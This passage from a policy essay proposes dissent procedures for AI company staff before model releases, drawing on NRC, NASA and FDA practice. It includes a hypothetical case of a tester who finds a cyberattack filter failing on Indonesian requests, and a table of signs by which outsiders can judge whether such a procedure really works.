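An AI company has good reason to keep some details secret, since a dissent may reveal exactly how to defeat a safeguard. The company could give the full file to the board's safety committee, an outside assessor and the people deciding on the release, and give staff a summary without the dangerous details. It could also publish yearly figures and short descriptions of closed cases.

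Everyone who must approve the release should also see the objection before the decision. At the NRC, a non-concurrence goes back to everyone who has already agreed to the draft, and they may withdraw their agreement. At an AI company, an adviser who approved a release on Monday would then hear about a serious flaw that a tester described on Tuesday.

### Objections to a company procedure

Companies choose their own release dates, and the NRC's trials weaken any argument from executives that AI releases come too fast for a dissent procedure. Urgent security fixes need an exception because waiting could leave users exposed. A company could install such a fix immediately and consider any dissent afterwards.

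The company's lawyers may have a stronger argument, since a memo warning that a model is dangerous could be devastating in court. The NRC's non-concurrence form labels the employee's and supervisor's sections as personal views and gives the agency's position in a separate section, which makes misunderstandings less likely. Without a procedure, the same warning may be in an unanswered e-mail, which could look worse.

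Dissents can also leak. In 2017 more than 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent memo against President Trump's travel ban on several Muslim-majority countries. The memo reached the press, and the White House press secretary said such staff "should either get with the program or they can go". A memo about a software filter would probably have few signers and attract less attention, but one about a famous model could be very tempting to leak. The company should therefore keep the most dangerous technical details in a separate document with fewer readers.

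Managers may also fear that hundreds of filings would swamp the reviewers, but other organisations have had too few. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and now gets about ten dissents or fewer annually. The FDA's drug centre, with over 5,000 employees, received two differing professional opinions in nine years, although staff there can also take disputes up through their managers. If one person keeps filing the same complaint without new evidence, the company can settle it without a panel, as Harrison proposes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) similarly recommends providing ways to settle disputes without escalating them and matching the response to the importance of the issue.

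Employees' shares create a conflict of interest that NASA's engineers do not have. A successful release may make everyone on the panel richer, and a dissenter who loses her job may also lose her unvested shares. The company could reduce the problem by putting an outsider with no shares on each panel and promising in employment contracts that no one will lose shares for filing a dissent. These steps would not remove the problem completely, because a delay might still lower the value of employees' shares.

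A dissent office funded by the board could give an AI company a counterpart to NASA's independent technical authorities, which it now lacks. The office would have similar independence, since NASA's technical authorities also work for NASA. Recruiting its staff would be harder, because they would need to understand a new model well enough to challenge its developers without having helped to build it. Some could come from the company's other model teams, and others could be outside assessors.

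### A dissent on day six

In this hypothetical case, a company plans to offer a new model through its website on day ten of a release timetable. Okafor, a tester, is checking a filter that should block requests for help with cyberattacks. It works well in English, but 14 of her 40 test requests in Indonesian get through. The release manager thinks her sample is too small to justify a delay. Okafor files a dissent on day six. The table does not account for weekends.

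| Day | Release waits | Release may proceed at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The company finishes its planned tests and drafts the release report. | The same |
| 6 | Okafor files, and the release stops automatically. | Okafor files, and the release date stays the same. |
| 7 | A panel forms, with one member from her list. It agrees on the issues with her and the release manager. | The same |
| 8–10 | The panel tests the filter in five more languages. Customers do not get the model on day 10. | The panel runs the same tests. On the morning of day 10 the chief executive releases the model, gives written reasons and informs the board's safety committee. |
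| 11 | The panel reports. | The same |
| 12 | The chief executive decides in the morning. | The chief executive decides in the morning whether to leave the model online. |

Suppose the panel finds that 150 of its 500 test requests, or 30%, get through the filter, and engineers need four days to fix it. If the company delays the release until then, customers get the model on day 16, six days late. If it released the model on day 10 as planned, it has to restrict it on day 12. Suppose also that people writing in the five languages send a million requests a day, and one in 5,000 is for help with an attack. The filter would miss 60 of those 200 dangerous requests each day, so the model could answer 120 in the two days before the restriction.

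If Okafor is wrong because she accidentally tested an old version of the filter, delaying the release would get the model to customers two days late for no benefit. She could still appeal to the board's safety committee, but the release would not wait for the appeal unless the committee asked for a delay.

Both rules are cruder than necessary, because Okafor never objected to a release in English. The company could release the model in English on day ten and block other languages until the panel reports. She and the release manager would probably notice this option while writing down what they agreed on. The best rule is therefore to hold the release by default but let the chief executive narrow the hold to the disputed part. A partial hold would not work if the company were publishing the model's weights.

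Okafor could also have avoided the delay by testing the filter and filing on day two, because the same procedure would then have finished on day eight. The company can help testers file early by giving them access to the finished safeguards at the start of the timetable.

### How an outsider could tell whether it works

A company could publish an excellent procedure and then ignore it. Journalists, regulators and job applicants cannot read most internal files, but they can look for several signs:

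| Where to look | Working procedure | Paper procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | They name who decides, the deadline and who can lift a hold. | They promise that leaders welcome every view. |
| Documents released with a model | They state whether any dissent was still open at release. | They give only the company's conclusion. |
| Yearly figures | They include outcomes, response times and complaints of retaliation. | They are missing, or give only the number of dissents. |
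| Summaries of closed cases | The replies deal with the dissenter's evidence, and some dissenters win. | The replies repeat the original decision. |
| Surveys of past dissenters | The company publishes the results, even if they are embarrassing. | The company does not ask. |
| Outside assessors | They can choose which files to read and talk to dissenters in private. | They see the files that managers select. |

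POGO recommends that agencies publish annual figures on retaliation and the use of their dissent procedures, with a summary of each concern and its resolution. An AI company that did the same would need a central register. According to POGO, NASA has no such register and keeps the records of each dissent wherever managers handled it. This helps explain why total numbers of dissents at NASA are hard to find.

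Comparing dates is a better check than counting dissents, since the count is not very informative by itself, as Harrison points out. The relevant dates in each case are when the employee filed, when someone answered and when the model came out. If the answers regularly come after the release, employees can report dissent, but the company is not resolving it in time to affect the release.
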